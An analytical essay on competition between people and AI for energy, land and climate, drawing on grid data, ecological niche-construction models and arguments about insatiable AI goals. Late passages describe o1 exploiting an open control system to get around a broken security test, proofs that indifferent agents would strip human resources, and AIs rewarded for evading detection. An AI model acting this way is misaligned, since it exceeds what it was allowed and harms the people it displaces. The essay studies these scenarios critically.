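Better efficiency hasn't reduced AI's total energy use. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But people now use AI more and give it harder work, and some of these newer tasks take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Similarly, a species that needs less food per head doesn't leave more for its competitors if its numbers grow to match. It is also a stronger competitor, because it can survive when food is scarcer (it has a lower R*).

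Humans and AI both need more and more cooling. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. According to the IEA, by 2027 a single rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and its operators would have to remove as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce. People also need more cooling, mostly because of the weather. Evans reports that cooling will account for 40% of the next decade's growth in useful energy, the energy left after conversion losses.

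### Are data centres raising people's electricity bills?

Data centres and households both need electricity, but demand from data centres does not always raise household rates. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) found that data centres modestly lowered average household electricity rates in the United States between 2015 and 2024.

This is possible because much of an electricity bill pays for power lines and other equipment that cost about the same however much electricity they deliver. Suppose a network costs $100 million a year and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover it. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the network has the spare capacity, that charge falls to 8 cents.

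Comparing states directly could be misleading, since companies may choose states where they expect cheap power. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan gave each state, because fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and data centres tend to follow the cables. If the plan affects electricity prices only through data centres, after accounting for population and income, highway length can be used to estimate their effect on prices. By this method, each 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered household electricity rates by about 0.4%.

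I would not lean hard on the exact number.

The estimated effect was half as large for 2019 to 2024, and a test of year-to-year changes found no effect. A state's highway mileage might also be correlated with other things that affect prices, such as cheap land for power plants. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies largely fund. Still, the study is good evidence that a new data centre need not raise its neighbours' bills.

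However, the data end in 2024, and the mechanism depends on the grid having spare capacity or being cheap to expand. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect.

That may have happened in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks, and customers cover the cost. Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from four recent auctions to data centres. A month later, Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reported that PJM's total wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion so far that year. The 9% in that title is a share of all wholesale costs,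 which include more than the auction charges.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put most of the blame on PJM itself. They rebuilt its planning model and estimated that errors in it would cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy forecasts to industry clients, so it isn't neutral. Still, the two explanations are compatible, because new demand costs more when a badly designed auction sets the price.

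Some of the feared costs come from data centres that don't exist yet. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could needlessly cost consumers billions of dollars.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if companies built all 371 announced data-centre projects, totalling 38.9 gigawatts, by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Building gas plants near the data centres cuts the increase to 0.92 cents.

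PJM's higher costs are documented, but data centres' share of them is an estimate and the Texas increase is a projection.

### Grid connections, water and land

Delays in connecting to the grid are already holding back data centres. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) identifies power grids, not chips, as the bottleneck. Morales counts 93 large AI sites with a combined projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts, almost as much power as all the world's data centres used on average in 2025.

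Some American developers are building their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. By the IEA's count, about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. A plant that powers a data centre without the grid needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, and turbines are scarce. The agency also expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. It is harder to tell how often data centres delay grid connections for homes and factories.

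The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centres consumed about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used to generate their electricity. People withdraw about 7,000 times as much from rivers, lakes and aquifers, mostly for farming. These figures give little support to fears that AI will cause a general water shortage. But one large data centre can use 2 million litres a day, which matters a great deal if the local aquifer is already shrinking.

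Land is even less scarce for data centres at their present size. Solar farms in sunny places could supply all their electricity from about 5,500 square kilometres, an area equal to roughly 0.01% of the world's farmland. Local opposition is a more serious obstacle. Watten and colleagues cite a poll in which about 70% of Americans opposed having data centres near them, and many towns have suspended construction.

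Data centres can use a large share of the electricity in one area even if their global share is small. They use over 20% of Virginia's electricity, because companies build where there are already cables, customers and power lines, which is also where people live.

### The competitors are still people

So far, this competition is among people and companies, not between humanity and AI. When a data centre and a household in Ohio need the same electricity, the buyers are a company and a family. The company's customers and shareholders are mostly people.

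Those people set the rules for who goes without in a shortage. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) describes a PJM proposal to cut power to some large new users first when the grid is under strain. The proposal, which was awaiting federal approval in August, would apply from June 2027 to those that hadn't secured their own supply. If a heatwave strained the grid, data centres covered by the rule would lose power before homes did, even though the data centres are much richer customers.

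AI systems that people own could still displace other users of a resource. Farmers own cattle, for example, yet cattle have taken over much of the land that wild mammals once used. Unlike wild mammals, households can vote, sue and lobby for rules like PJM's. It would be a different kind of competition if AI systems themselves came to control the money and the power plants.

### How the overlap grows with scale

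Suppose AI ran entirely on solar farms in deserts. Bardi gives the average sunlight at the best sites on Earth as about 200 watts per square metre. Panels that convert a fifth of it produce 40 watts per square metre of panel. If gaps and access roads take up three quarters of the site, the site produces 10 watts per square metre of land.

| Average power used by AI | What it equals | Multiple of data centres' use in 2025 | Land under solar farms (km²) |
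|---|---|---|---|
| 55 gigawatts | Data centres in 2025 | 1 | 5,500 |
| 114 gigawatts | IEA projection for data centres in 2030 | 2 | 11,400 |
| 800 gigawatts | The metabolism of all living people | 14 | 80,000 |
| 3,200 gigawatts | All electricity used in 2025 | 58 | 320,000 |
| 20 terawatts | All the energy people use today | 360 | 2 million |
| 90 terawatts | Output of a Sahara covered in solar farms | 1,600 | 9 million |
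| 1,220 terawatts | 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 22,000 | 122 million |

AI could grow more than a thousandfold without needing any farmland if its builders used only deserts. At the scale in the last row of the table, it would take about four fifths of all the land on Earth. The overlap between what humans and AI need therefore depends on AI's size and can range from slight to almost complete, whereas the simplest Lotka–Volterra models treat overlap as fixed.

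Nuclear plants, or satellites that beam power down, would take much less land, but they would be limited by the extra heat they add to Earth, since almost all the energy anyone uses ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground add fairly little heat because they mostly capture sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway.

Averaged over the whole globe, including the night side, sunlight reaches Earth at about 340 watts per square metre. Earth reflects about 100 of those watts back into space and absorbs the other 240. Over its 510 trillion square metres, that comes to about 122,000 terawatts. One per cent of this is 1,220 terawatts, about 60 times as much power as people use today.

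To get rid of 1% more heat, the planet has to warm up. The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so radiating 1% more requires a temperature about a quarter of 1% higher. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), so it would have to warm by about 0.64 °C. The actual warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which adds nearly 4 watts per square metre, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. At the same rate, an extra 2.4 watts per square metre of waste heat would warm it by a little under 2 °C.

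That would add to the warming from greenhouse gases, which Evans, reporting the IEA's outlook, puts at 2.4 °C or more this century. With ten times as much waste heat, the warming calculated from the radiation law is 6 °C, not counting feedbacks.

Today's 20 terawatts of waste heat warms the planet by only about 0.03 °C. Data centres would have to double their energy use more than 14 times to reach the 1% level on their own. At the pace the IEA projects to 2030, this would take about 70 years. Machines that built more machines and doubled their energy use every year would reach it in under 15 years.

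Heat is also a poor safeguard for people because it would harm them before it harmed an AI. Chips can run at 70 or 80 °C, while heat kills people and their crops at much lower temperatures. Hotter surroundings make chips harder to cool, but a few degrees of warming would be a modest problem for an AI and a disaster for farming. *Paramecium aurelia* had a similar advantage in some of Gause's cultures because it tolerated waste better than its competitor.

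### Would AI leave the Earth to people?

Bardi accepts that AI could cover farmland with solar panels, leaving humans "paneled out", but he expects the competition for land to be temporary. He compares the future boundary between humans and AI to the treeline on a mountain. Trees shade out grass lower down, but they can't grow above a certain height, where grass grows without competition from them.

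Part of Bardi's boundary is geographical. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and do worse in cloudy, humid or far northern places. He estimates that 30% to 40% of ice-free land is bad for solar power but decent for people.

The rest of Bardi's case depends on space. A panel orbiting the Sun at Earth's distance receives about 1,360 watts per square metre all the time, nearly seven times the average at the best sites on the ground. He thinks the practical advantage is closer to ten or fifteen times. The Moon has silicon and aluminium, asteroids have iron and nickel, and lifting these materials from there takes less energy than lifting them from Earth. He acknowledges that computers in space need protection from radiation and large surfaces to shed their heat, but he considers both problems solvable.

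The energy needed to reach orbit is too small to keep AI on Earth. A present-day kerosene rocket burns roughly 400 megajoules of fuel for each kilogram it delivers to low orbit. A solar satellite that produced 100 watts per kilogram would take less than seven weeks to generate the energy used to launch it. Once AI had the necessary factories and rockets, most of its growth could plausibly happen in space.

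But those factories and rockets would at first have to be built on Earth, where all the chip plants, mines, power stations and launch sites are. An AI that wanted to expand into space as fast as possible might therefore begin by expanding as fast as possible on the ground. If solar farms large enough to power today's data centres doubled in area every year, they would cover more land than the Sahara in 11 years. Whether the AI moved into space before or after that point would greatly affect people who live off nearby land.

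The comparison with the treeline also overstates the barrier. Trees can't grow above the treeline, but solar panels still work in Scotland, though less well than in Egypt. Bardi concedes that AI could cover the cloudier regions too, and his argument relies on AI preferring better sites. That is a sensible guess about where AI would go first, but it doesn't show that AI would stop there. Whether it would stop depends on what it wants and on what it would lose by sparing the Earth.

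Bardi's forecast also includes considerable losses for people. He expects AI to keep some equatorial land for mining and to dig up whatever minerals humans haven't already taken. People would live in the temperate and polar regions, recycling the ruins of the previous civilisation, with less technology and a smaller population. He describes this as peaceful coexistence, and it involves no fighting, but it would still partly displace people.

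Even a short period of competition could cause a much worse outcome. The world's grain stocks would last only months, so people would not survive a decade without most of their farmland, even if the machines then left permanently.

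## What changes when a competitor can reshape its environment?

In most of the models so far, food arrives at a set rate, as it did in Gause's tubes, and the competitors can't change it. People can increase their food supply by irrigating dry land, draining marshes and making fertiliser from air. An AI that covered a desert with solar panels would likewise change how much energy anyone could use. Resources are still finite, so step 1 of the resource argument holds, but the amount within reach depends on what the competitors build.

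Reshaping the environment can save a weaker competitor or eliminate it. The outcome depends on who can use the changes and sometimes on who started first.

### Beavers and earthworms

Jones, Lawton and Shachak (1994), in *Organisms as ecosystem engineers*, introduced the term "ecosystem engineer" for an animal or plant that changes the supply of resources to other species by changing the physical state of materials. A beaver, for example, turns living trees into a dam. The dam creates a pond, which alters the flow of water, sediment and nutrients for everything nearby, sometimes for centuries. Being food for another species, as a mouse is for an owl, doesn't count as engineering under their definition.

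Some ecosystem engineers change their surroundings just by growing. A forest shades the ground, slows the wind and holds the soil in place, and a coral reef slows the current. Humans, like beavers, mostly reshape materials outside their bodies, and Jones and colleagues considered us the supreme example. The effects of engineering range from small, as with a songbird's nest, to very large. Jones and colleagues expected the largest effects from species whose individuals each do a lot, live at high density over a wide area for a long time, and leave structures that last.

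Niche construction is a broader idea. *Niche Construction* (Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, 2003) uses the term for all the ways in which organisms alter their own or each other's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. This includes relocation because, as the philosopher Rose Trappes (2021) explains, an animal that moves changes the environment it experiences.

Their main interest was evolution. The geneticist Richard Lewontin had summarised the usual view of it in two equations, where O is the state of the organisms and E the state of the environment:

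dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

Lewontin thought the equation for how an environment changes should be dE/dt = g(O, E), where O is the organisms and E is the environment, because organisms change the environment that then acts on them. A model in which the environment follows its own course and organisms only respond to it leaves out this effect.

Earthworms, for example, descend from animals that lived in water, and they still have kidneys suited to fresh water. They cope on land largely by changing the soil to suit them, through tunnelling, producing mucus and dragging leaves underground, and have changed less themselves. Each generation also starts life in soil that earlier worms have improved.

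Odling-Smee and colleagues call this ecological inheritance and compare it to inheriting property. A beaver pond goes to whoever lives there next, whereas parents pass genes only to their own offspring. AI systems have already inherited a great deal this way, since people built the power grids and wrote most of the text that made these systems possible. People would likewise inherit any changes an AI made to the land, water and air.

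### Does niche construction add anything to evolutionary theory?

Biologists agree that organisms can reshape their environments, as beavers do by building dams, but they disagree about whether this requires a new theory. Odling-Smee and colleagues wanted this process, called niche construction, to rank "after natural selection, as a second major participant in evolution". In their review *Niche Markets*, Manning and Godfray (2004) called Odling-Smee and colleagues' book "a work of advocacy".

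Ten years later Kevin Laland, who co-wrote the book, joined four sceptics to set out where they disagreed. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) explains the same case in two ways. All human babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can, and those adults are more common where people have a long history of dairy farming. The sceptics see this as ordinary natural selection. Dairy farming changed the environment, and genes for digesting milk in adulthood then spread, just as genes for thicker fur might spread in a colder climate. The sceptics recognise four evolutionary processes (selection, mutation, migration and random drift) and think niche construction can trigger them.

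Laland replies that this treats the cause of the episode as background. People took up dairy farming without any gene for it spreading first. By keeping it up for generations, they steered natural selection in a particular direction, which a change in the weather doesn't do. He also points out that biologists using the standard approach long believed, wrongly, that the genes for digesting milk had spread before the farming. The sceptics answer that the correct order fits the standard theory equally well, and they want a prediction that the standard theory couldn't explain.

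The sceptics seem to have the better of this argument. The definition of niche construction is so broad that it includes the layer of warm air around a mammal, and Laland agrees that the standard approach can be used to study any of these cases. But the dispute doesn't affect the question of who survives competition, because both sides accept that organisms change the conditions that others live under. It matters more for that question that neither side argues that niche construction tends to help the builder's neighbours. Laland expects it to help the builder on average, at least in the short term, while the sceptics see no general tendency even for the builder.

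### More food for the winner

A small model shows when it does help them. Species A and B live on the same food. When the amount of food available is R, each population grows per head at these rates:

A: 0.2R − 0.2

B: 0.1R − 0.2

A holds steady when R is 1 and B when R is 2, the same R* values as in the earlier example. Let the letters A and B also stand for the number of individuals. The food then changes at the rate

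dR/dt = k(S − R) − 0.2RA − 0.1RB

where S is the level that food would reach if nobody ate it and k is how quickly it recovers. Suppose S is 11 and k is 1. On its own, A grows to 50 individuals, which keep the food down to 1. Any B that arrives shrinks by 0.1 per head and dies out.

In *Niche construction in the light of niche theory*, Kylafis and Loreau (2011) let one species raise the supply from k to k + nA, where n is the contribution of each individual. Plants that add nitrogen to the soil work roughly like this. If n is 0.01, the population of A doubles to 100. But A still eats the food down to 1, so B still dies out. The larger supply only increases the population of A, much as farming greatly increased the total weight of mammals without saving the wild ones.

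In an earlier model, Kylafis and Loreau (2008), in *Ecological and evolutionary consequences of niche construction for its agent*, found that plants that increase their own nutrient supply can persist on soil too poor to sustain them otherwise.

B needs something that A doesn't eat. Suppose each A releases 0.04 units of a by-product per unit of time, the by-product decays at a rate of 0.5, and B can live on both the by-product and the original food. Fifty A's keep 4 units of by-product in the environment. When a few B's arrive, they gain 0.1 per head from the food and 0.4 from the by-product, and lose 0.2 to deaths, so their population grows at 0.3 per head. The two populations settle at 43.75 A's and 12.5 B's, and each recovers if it becomes rare. A's population is an eighth smaller than it was alone because B still eats some of the shared food.

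Larger models allow the same kind of rescue. In *Environmental engineering is an emergent feature of diverse ecosystems* (2017), consumers that produced shared benefits to their own detriment allowed species to persist that could not have survived in isolation. An AI industry could similarly help people by leaving them cheap electricity, medicines or better crops. In the model with A and B, though, B is safe only as long as A has no use for the by-product. If A also came to live on it, and used it more efficiently than B, B would again be at risk.

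### When one side's improvement is the other's poison

A builder can also win without being better than its competitor at collecting food. *Sphagnum*, the moss that forms peat bogs, creates cold, waterlogged ground with little oxygen, which stunts other plants. In Kylafis and Loreau's model, the moss reduces its competitor's ability to take up nutrients.

In the same model, suppose B is the moss and there is no by-product. Each individual of B now cuts A's uptake by 1.5%. On its own, B levels off at 45 individuals with the food at 2. That is twice as much food as A normally needs, but A can take up only about a third of what it otherwise would. A's population therefore shrinks by 0.07 per head, and A loses even though it has the lower R*.

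The rise of oxygen is the largest example. Early bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen as waste, and over billions of years they and their successors raised its share of the air to today's 21%. Oxygen damages unprotected cells, so many microbes that had done well without it could then live only where it didn't reach, such as in mud and, much later, in animals' guts. We don't know how many kinds died out, because microbes leave few fossils. The bacteria caused this harm without competing for anything their neighbours needed. In MIRI's scenario where machines overheat the planet, heat plays the same role as oxygen.

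Oxygen also benefited other organisms, including us, because cells that use it get far more energy from their food. The palaeontologist Douglas Erwin (2008) argues that ecosystem engineering has increased over the history of life and helped to raise diversity. But this does little for the species already present when the environment changes. Many of the organisms that benefited from oxygen evolved long after it began to build up.

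The number of species that reshape their environment may matter too. In the computer model in *Diverse interactions and ecosystem engineering can stabilize community assembly*, a few of these "ecosystem engineers" made extinctions more common, while a larger number made them rarer. Nobody knows whether this applies to AI, but a single dominant system remaking the planet would be closer to the case with few engineers.

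### Who gets there first

The moss has an advantage only once it is established. If A is there first, it holds the food level at 1, and a small population of newly arrived moss declines at a per-capita rate of 0.1. So each species can keep the other out, and whichever becomes established first wins.

In the model, A can start to spread only while there are fewer than about 38 mosses, assuming the food supply adjusts quickly. Even then, it has to multiply before the moss does. Once the moss has passed that threshold, adding a few more A's makes no difference, although the same number might have decided the outcome earlier.

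Soil life can create the same kind of contest. *Environmental context alters plant–soil feedback effects on plant coexistence* simulated two plant species that coexisted in sterile soil. When one of them gained a helpful microbe of its own, it drove out the other. When each had its own microbe, the species that arrived first won. In a related result from the model in *Ecotone formation through ecological niche construction*, species that strongly altered their environment could keep the same place in either of two lasting states, each with different environmental conditions.

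Starting conditions can determine whether any species survives. In *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon*, Champagnat, Fritsch and colleagues (2026) modelled two specialist species, each of which uses up its own resource while building the other's niche. From some starting points, the two take turns being common and both persist. From others, one dies out quickly and the other follows much later, because nothing is left to maintain its niche.

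People are the established population today. They own the land, write the laws and live in a climate that suits them. But an established population keeps a newcomer out only if the newcomer can't grow while it is rare, and AI is growing fast in an environment that people built. Human choices drive that growth for now, so people have more influence over the outcome than they would once machines had rebuilt the environment to suit themselves.

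### Niche construction in recent work on technology and AI

Several writers have applied niche construction to technology in the past two years, mostly as an analogy. Hamilton's *Scaling the human niche* (2025) is an exception because it includes measurements. Hamilton notes that about 2,500 papers had used the phrase "human niche construction" by March 2023, but that few defined or quantified it. The changes involved in niche construction usually take several generations, which is too long for most fieldwork to observe and too short for most archaeology to detect.

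Hamilton compares energy use instead. The bodies of people in industrial societies use about as much energy as he would expect for mammals of our size. In 2014, people in the countries in his data used an average of 3,600 watts each outside their bodies, from 200 watts in South Sudan to 26,000 in Qatar. These figures show how far the human niche has expanded, but not how that expansion affected any particular competitor.

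In *Substrate-Agnostic 3x*, Likavčan (2026) argues that niche construction doesn't depend on what the builder is made of. Writing about the search for extraterrestrial life, he suggests that the signs of alien technology astronomers look for are a special case of niche construction. The argument is philosophical, but it supports applying these ideas to machines, since the model above doesn't require A or B to be alive.

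Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the term "niche construction" by analogy to AI agents that reshape codebases and the infrastructure for training AI. They use their mathematics to score AI systems on capability, trust, cost and compliance with national rules, and so work out which system suits which institution. They leave full testing against data to later work. Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Universe Learning Itself*, place niche construction in a story that runs from the Big Bang to machine learning, and say they aren't proposing a new biological model.

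### Which assumptions survive

The ecological results depend on assumptions that suit bacteria and diatoms. The table shows whether five of these assumptions hold for an agent that can plan and rebuild its surroundings.

| Assumption | Does it hold for such an agent? | What the change favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed traits | No | Coexistence if the agent changes what it uses, exclusion if it gets better at taking what others use |
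| Constant supply | In altered form, because supply depends on what the agent builds | Coexistence if others can use the extra supply, exclusion if it replaces theirs |
| Growth tied to resource intake | In altered form, because money and stored copies loosen the link | Mostly exclusion |
| No foresight | No | Whatever the agent is aiming for |
| Unavoidable trade-offs | Within one agent, yes. Between competitors, not necessarily. | Exclusion if the agent becomes better at everything, coexistence if it moves to unused resources |

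The Galápagos finches' beaks changed within a generation, but only because many birds starved. An AI system could change much faster. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways for a population to adjust after its environment changes. Natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long if well-adapted individuals are initially rare. Adjustment is faster if individuals pass on what they learn. If learning works well enough, adjustment is fastest when individuals also generate many variants of themselves and keep the best.

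Adding more variants brings diminishing returns. On the easiest problems, the gain in speed grows roughly as 2 log n, where n is the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10 did. On hard problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. These results come from a model, not from measurements of real AI systems, but they suggest that in any contest between people and AI, the AI's traits would change quickly while people would still need food and mild weather.

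**Constant supply.** In the example of the two algae, extra phosphate from an upstream farm was enough to turn coexistence into exclusion. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) maps this effect for two species and two resources. Both species persist if the supply falls within a wedge of the map, and one excludes the other if it falls on either side. Whoever controls the supply can therefore decide the outcome without acting directly on the competitor.

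Total supply can be a misleading guide. Replacing the wheat field with the solar farm, for example, can make the land yield far more energy but no food. *Linking modern coexistence theory and contemporary niche theory* relates this to Chesson's two quantities. Changing the ratio in which resources are supplied alters the fitness difference, whereas changing how much the competitors' effects on those resources overlap alters the niche difference. An AI that made more electricity at the expense of farmland would shift the ratio in its own favour.

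When *Paramecium* ran short of bacteria, its numbers stopped growing, which limited the pressure on its food supply. This limit is weaker if a population has another source of support. Because their owners feed them, pet cats can keep hunting a rare bird long after a wild cat would have starved or left. Similarly, AI companies can expand on investors' money before their systems earn enough to pay for the electricity.

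AI can also survive a shortage in storage. Like a dormant seed, a model on a disk needs almost no energy and can be restarted years later. By that measure, its R* is close to zero. Humans have no equivalent, so a long shortage would hurt them far more. But a stored model can't restart itself, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats the growth of an AI population as depending partly on whether people restore systems after a failure.

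Resource use depends only loosely on population size for people as well. An animal can eat only so much, but Hamilton's figures show that a person's energy use can grow enormously without any increase in population. Population size is therefore a poor measure of how much pressure either side puts on resources.

Beavers don't plan for the effects of a pond on frogs. An agent that plans could foresee an exclusion and prevent it by leaving a resource alone or building a substitute first. It could equally well see the value of a head start. In the moss example, a planner on either side would know that the outcome depended on the first few dozen plants and would act before there was any shortage.

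Foresight makes the outcome depend more on what the agent wants and whether that is the right goal. In Lo and Zhao's model of self-directed change, a system that judges its own variants by a faulty standard approaches the wrong behaviour faster when it searches harder. For example, a company might tell an AI to maximise the output of a region's power plants but forget to mention the rivers that cool them. An AI that planned better would then damage the rivers more.

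### Trade-offs

Most of the stable coexistence described so far depends on trade-offs, such as the one between competing well for phosphate and competing well for silicate in Tilman's diatoms. If one species could be best at everything, it would not have to leave any resources for the others.

Suppose each competitor has 10 points of ability to divide between collecting two resources. A puts 7 into the first and 3 into the second, and B does the opposite. Each is better at collecting a different resource, so they may be able to coexist. If A then redesigns itself to have 16 points, it can put 8 into each resource and beat B at both.

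A still faces a trade-off, because a point spent on one resource isn't available for the other. But this no longer protects B. The trade-off would protect B only if getting better at collecting B's resource made A so much worse at collecting its own that B kept an advantage somewhere. Similar species often face similar limits, since they are made of the same materials and work in much the same way. There is no guarantee that a human and a machine share such limits.

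*Geometry of ecological coexistence and niche differentiation* (2023) models how a change in one species can affect others. Lowering one parameter raised a single species' overall fitness, which first broke up the coexistence of two other species. As that species' fitness rose further, it led to different degrees of competitive exclusion.

Tools are one way around the trade-off between being a specialist and being a generalist. A woodpecker has a strong, pointed bill and a long tongue for getting insects out of wood. The woodpecker finch of the Galápagos has neither, but it learns to poke insects out with a cactus spine. It can then drop the spine and use its beak for something else. An AI could do this on a much larger scale, remaining a generalist overall while using specialized machines for mining, collecting sunlight and farming.

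People can use tools too. If A's extra 6 points come from a better solar panel and B buys the same panel, B also has 16 points and can again be the better collector of one resource. We should therefore compare machines acting for themselves with people equipped with the best machines they control. The independent machines' advantage could stay small as long as people can obtain and direct the same technology, but it could become very large if AI systems kept their improvements to themselves or made them faster than people could adopt them.

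An agent that can redesign itself may also stop competing. *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) concerns learners that choose between crowding around rich resources and moving to poorer, unused ones. Suppose a machine can gather 10 units a day on farmland or 6 in a desert. It would choose the farmland if the land were free, but it would do better in the desert if rent, taxes and lawsuits over the farmland cost it the equivalent of 5 units a day. People can therefore encourage AI to use other resources by making the ones people need expensive to take, provided they can enforce the cost.

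Experiments with artificial learners suggest that competition has to be severe to make them specialise. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), learners settled into separate niches when only the best performer in each round got to improve. With softer competition, they hedged by covering several niches. The learners competed with others like themselves, so this isn't evidence about humans and AI. But an AI without serious competition would have little pressure to specialise. In the ecological model in *Slow evolution towards generalism in a model of variable dietary range* (2026), diets also broadened gradually once dietary range could evolve.

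The effect on people depends largely on whether the agent switches to the new resource or adds it to what it already uses. An AI that left farmland for the desert would reduce its overlap with people, but one that kept the farmland and also took the desert could put people under more pressure than before, for the reason Chesson gave.

Some physical limits would remain however an AI redesigned its environment. Sunlight that a panel absorbs can't also grow the wheat underneath it. No panel can produce more energy than the sunlight hitting it contains, so one that now converts a fifth of that energy could never become more than five times as productive. To get ten times as much solar power, an AI would have to cover more ground or go into space. Almost all the energy it used would still end up as heat.

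These limits wouldn't protect farmland, though, because solar panels already get far more energy out of a hectare than wheat does.

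## Would AI systems keep expanding until humans had nothing left?

Two competitors can coexist stably only if each limits itself more than it limits the other. In Gause's test-tube experiments, *Paramecium aurelia* eventually stopped growing because food ran short, and the same shortage wiped out *P. caudatum*. An expanding AI would also run out of room at some point, but people would survive only if something slowed it while they still had farmland, water and a tolerable climate.

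Several things could stop an AI system's expansion before it left humans with nothing: a goal that the AI can finish, the resources and effort that further expansion takes, rival AI systems, enforceable rules, or some concern for humans. Step 4 of the resource argument, that the stronger party keeps expanding, depends on all of these failing or coming too late.

### A proof about indifferent agents

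Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics. Their model universe has n separate regions, and humans live in one of them. An agent scores the final state of each region (s₁, s₂ and so on) and adds up the scores:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent then follows whichever plan gives the highest total score. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there.

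Suppose the agent is indifferent to the human region and can get more resources from it than harvesting uses up, as a solar panel eventually returns more energy than it took to make. Suppose also that the surplus would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every best plan takes resources from the human region. For any plan that leaves the region alone, there is another that harvests it and uses the surplus elsewhere. The human region's score is the same under both plans and the rest of the total is higher under the harvesting plan, so leaving the region alone can't have been best.

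Their illustration is a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or spent. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. Burning one bit gives it enough energy to flip one other bit. Say there are four 0s outside the human region and four bits inside it. If the agent leaves the humans' bits alone, it has to burn two of its own 0s to flip the other two, which leaves it with two 1s. If it burns the humans' bits instead, it can flip all four of its 0s and get four 1s.

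An agent that cares slightly about the human region may still destroy it. Suppose the humans' four bits are all 1s and the agent values each a tenth as much as a 1 elsewhere. Burning one to flip a 0 outside loses 0.1 and gains 1, so the agent still burns all four. If it cared a lot about the region, it would set every bit there to 1, even if the inhabitants preferred some other pattern.

The proof is valid, but it depends heavily on the condition that extra resources raise the agent's score. If every bit outside the human region is already a 1, burning the humans' bits gains the agent nothing, so an indifferent agent has no reason to burn them or to spare them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that real systems can't search through every possible plan, and that their model handles other powerful agents only crudely. The theorem describes what an indifferent agent with a use for everything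 would do, but it doesn't establish whether AI systems will be like that.

### Why AI goals might have no limit

A goal is insatiable if more resources would always help to fulfill it further. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a mixture of goals is insatiable if any one of them is. People want only so much oxygen, but they may never run out of ways to improve the world. Likewise, an AI with 99 satiable goals and one insatiable goal would put all its spare resources into the insatiable one, however weak it was.

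A weak insatiable goal makes an AI certain to expand only when it loses almost nothing by expanding. If an extra hectare adds 1 point to the AI's score but taking it subtracts 5, because of a fight or because it damages something else the AI values, the AI scores higher without the hectare.

Yudkowsky also expects commercial pressure to produce AI systems that don't stop. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He cites o1, a model OpenAI tested in 2024, as an example of what developers do want. One security test required o1 to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a fault in the test equipment had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control system that someone had left open, and used it to start a new copy of the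 program with an instruction to print the string.

The model was impressively persistent, but that doesn't make it insatiable. It went to great lengths to get one string of text, and one string was enough. Similarly, a builder might work all weekend to finish one roof without going on to start another. Companies profit from AI that solves harder problems, but most customers are paying for a job to be finished.

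Yudkowsky's better argument is that many companies will build many systems, and only one of them has to keep expanding. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) develops this idea. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as there is variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well those traits spread. AI systems vary, developers copy the designs that do well, and some designs attract more users and money than others.

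Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and a competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and likely to go unnoticed. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems like the second and to push companies to check their AI systems less. He concludes that making some AI systems safe won't be enough if others outcompete them.

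As with the two savers in Hardin's bank, a modest difference in growth rates is enough for the faster-growing AI systems to end up with nearly all the computing power, even if no individual system changes its goals. Suppose systems that limit their growth start with 99% of all AI computing power and expand it by 10% a year, while the other systems start with 1% and expand it by 20%. The faster-growing systems catch up after 53 years and control 99% after 106. If the same growth rates apply every month instead, the reversal takes less than nine years.

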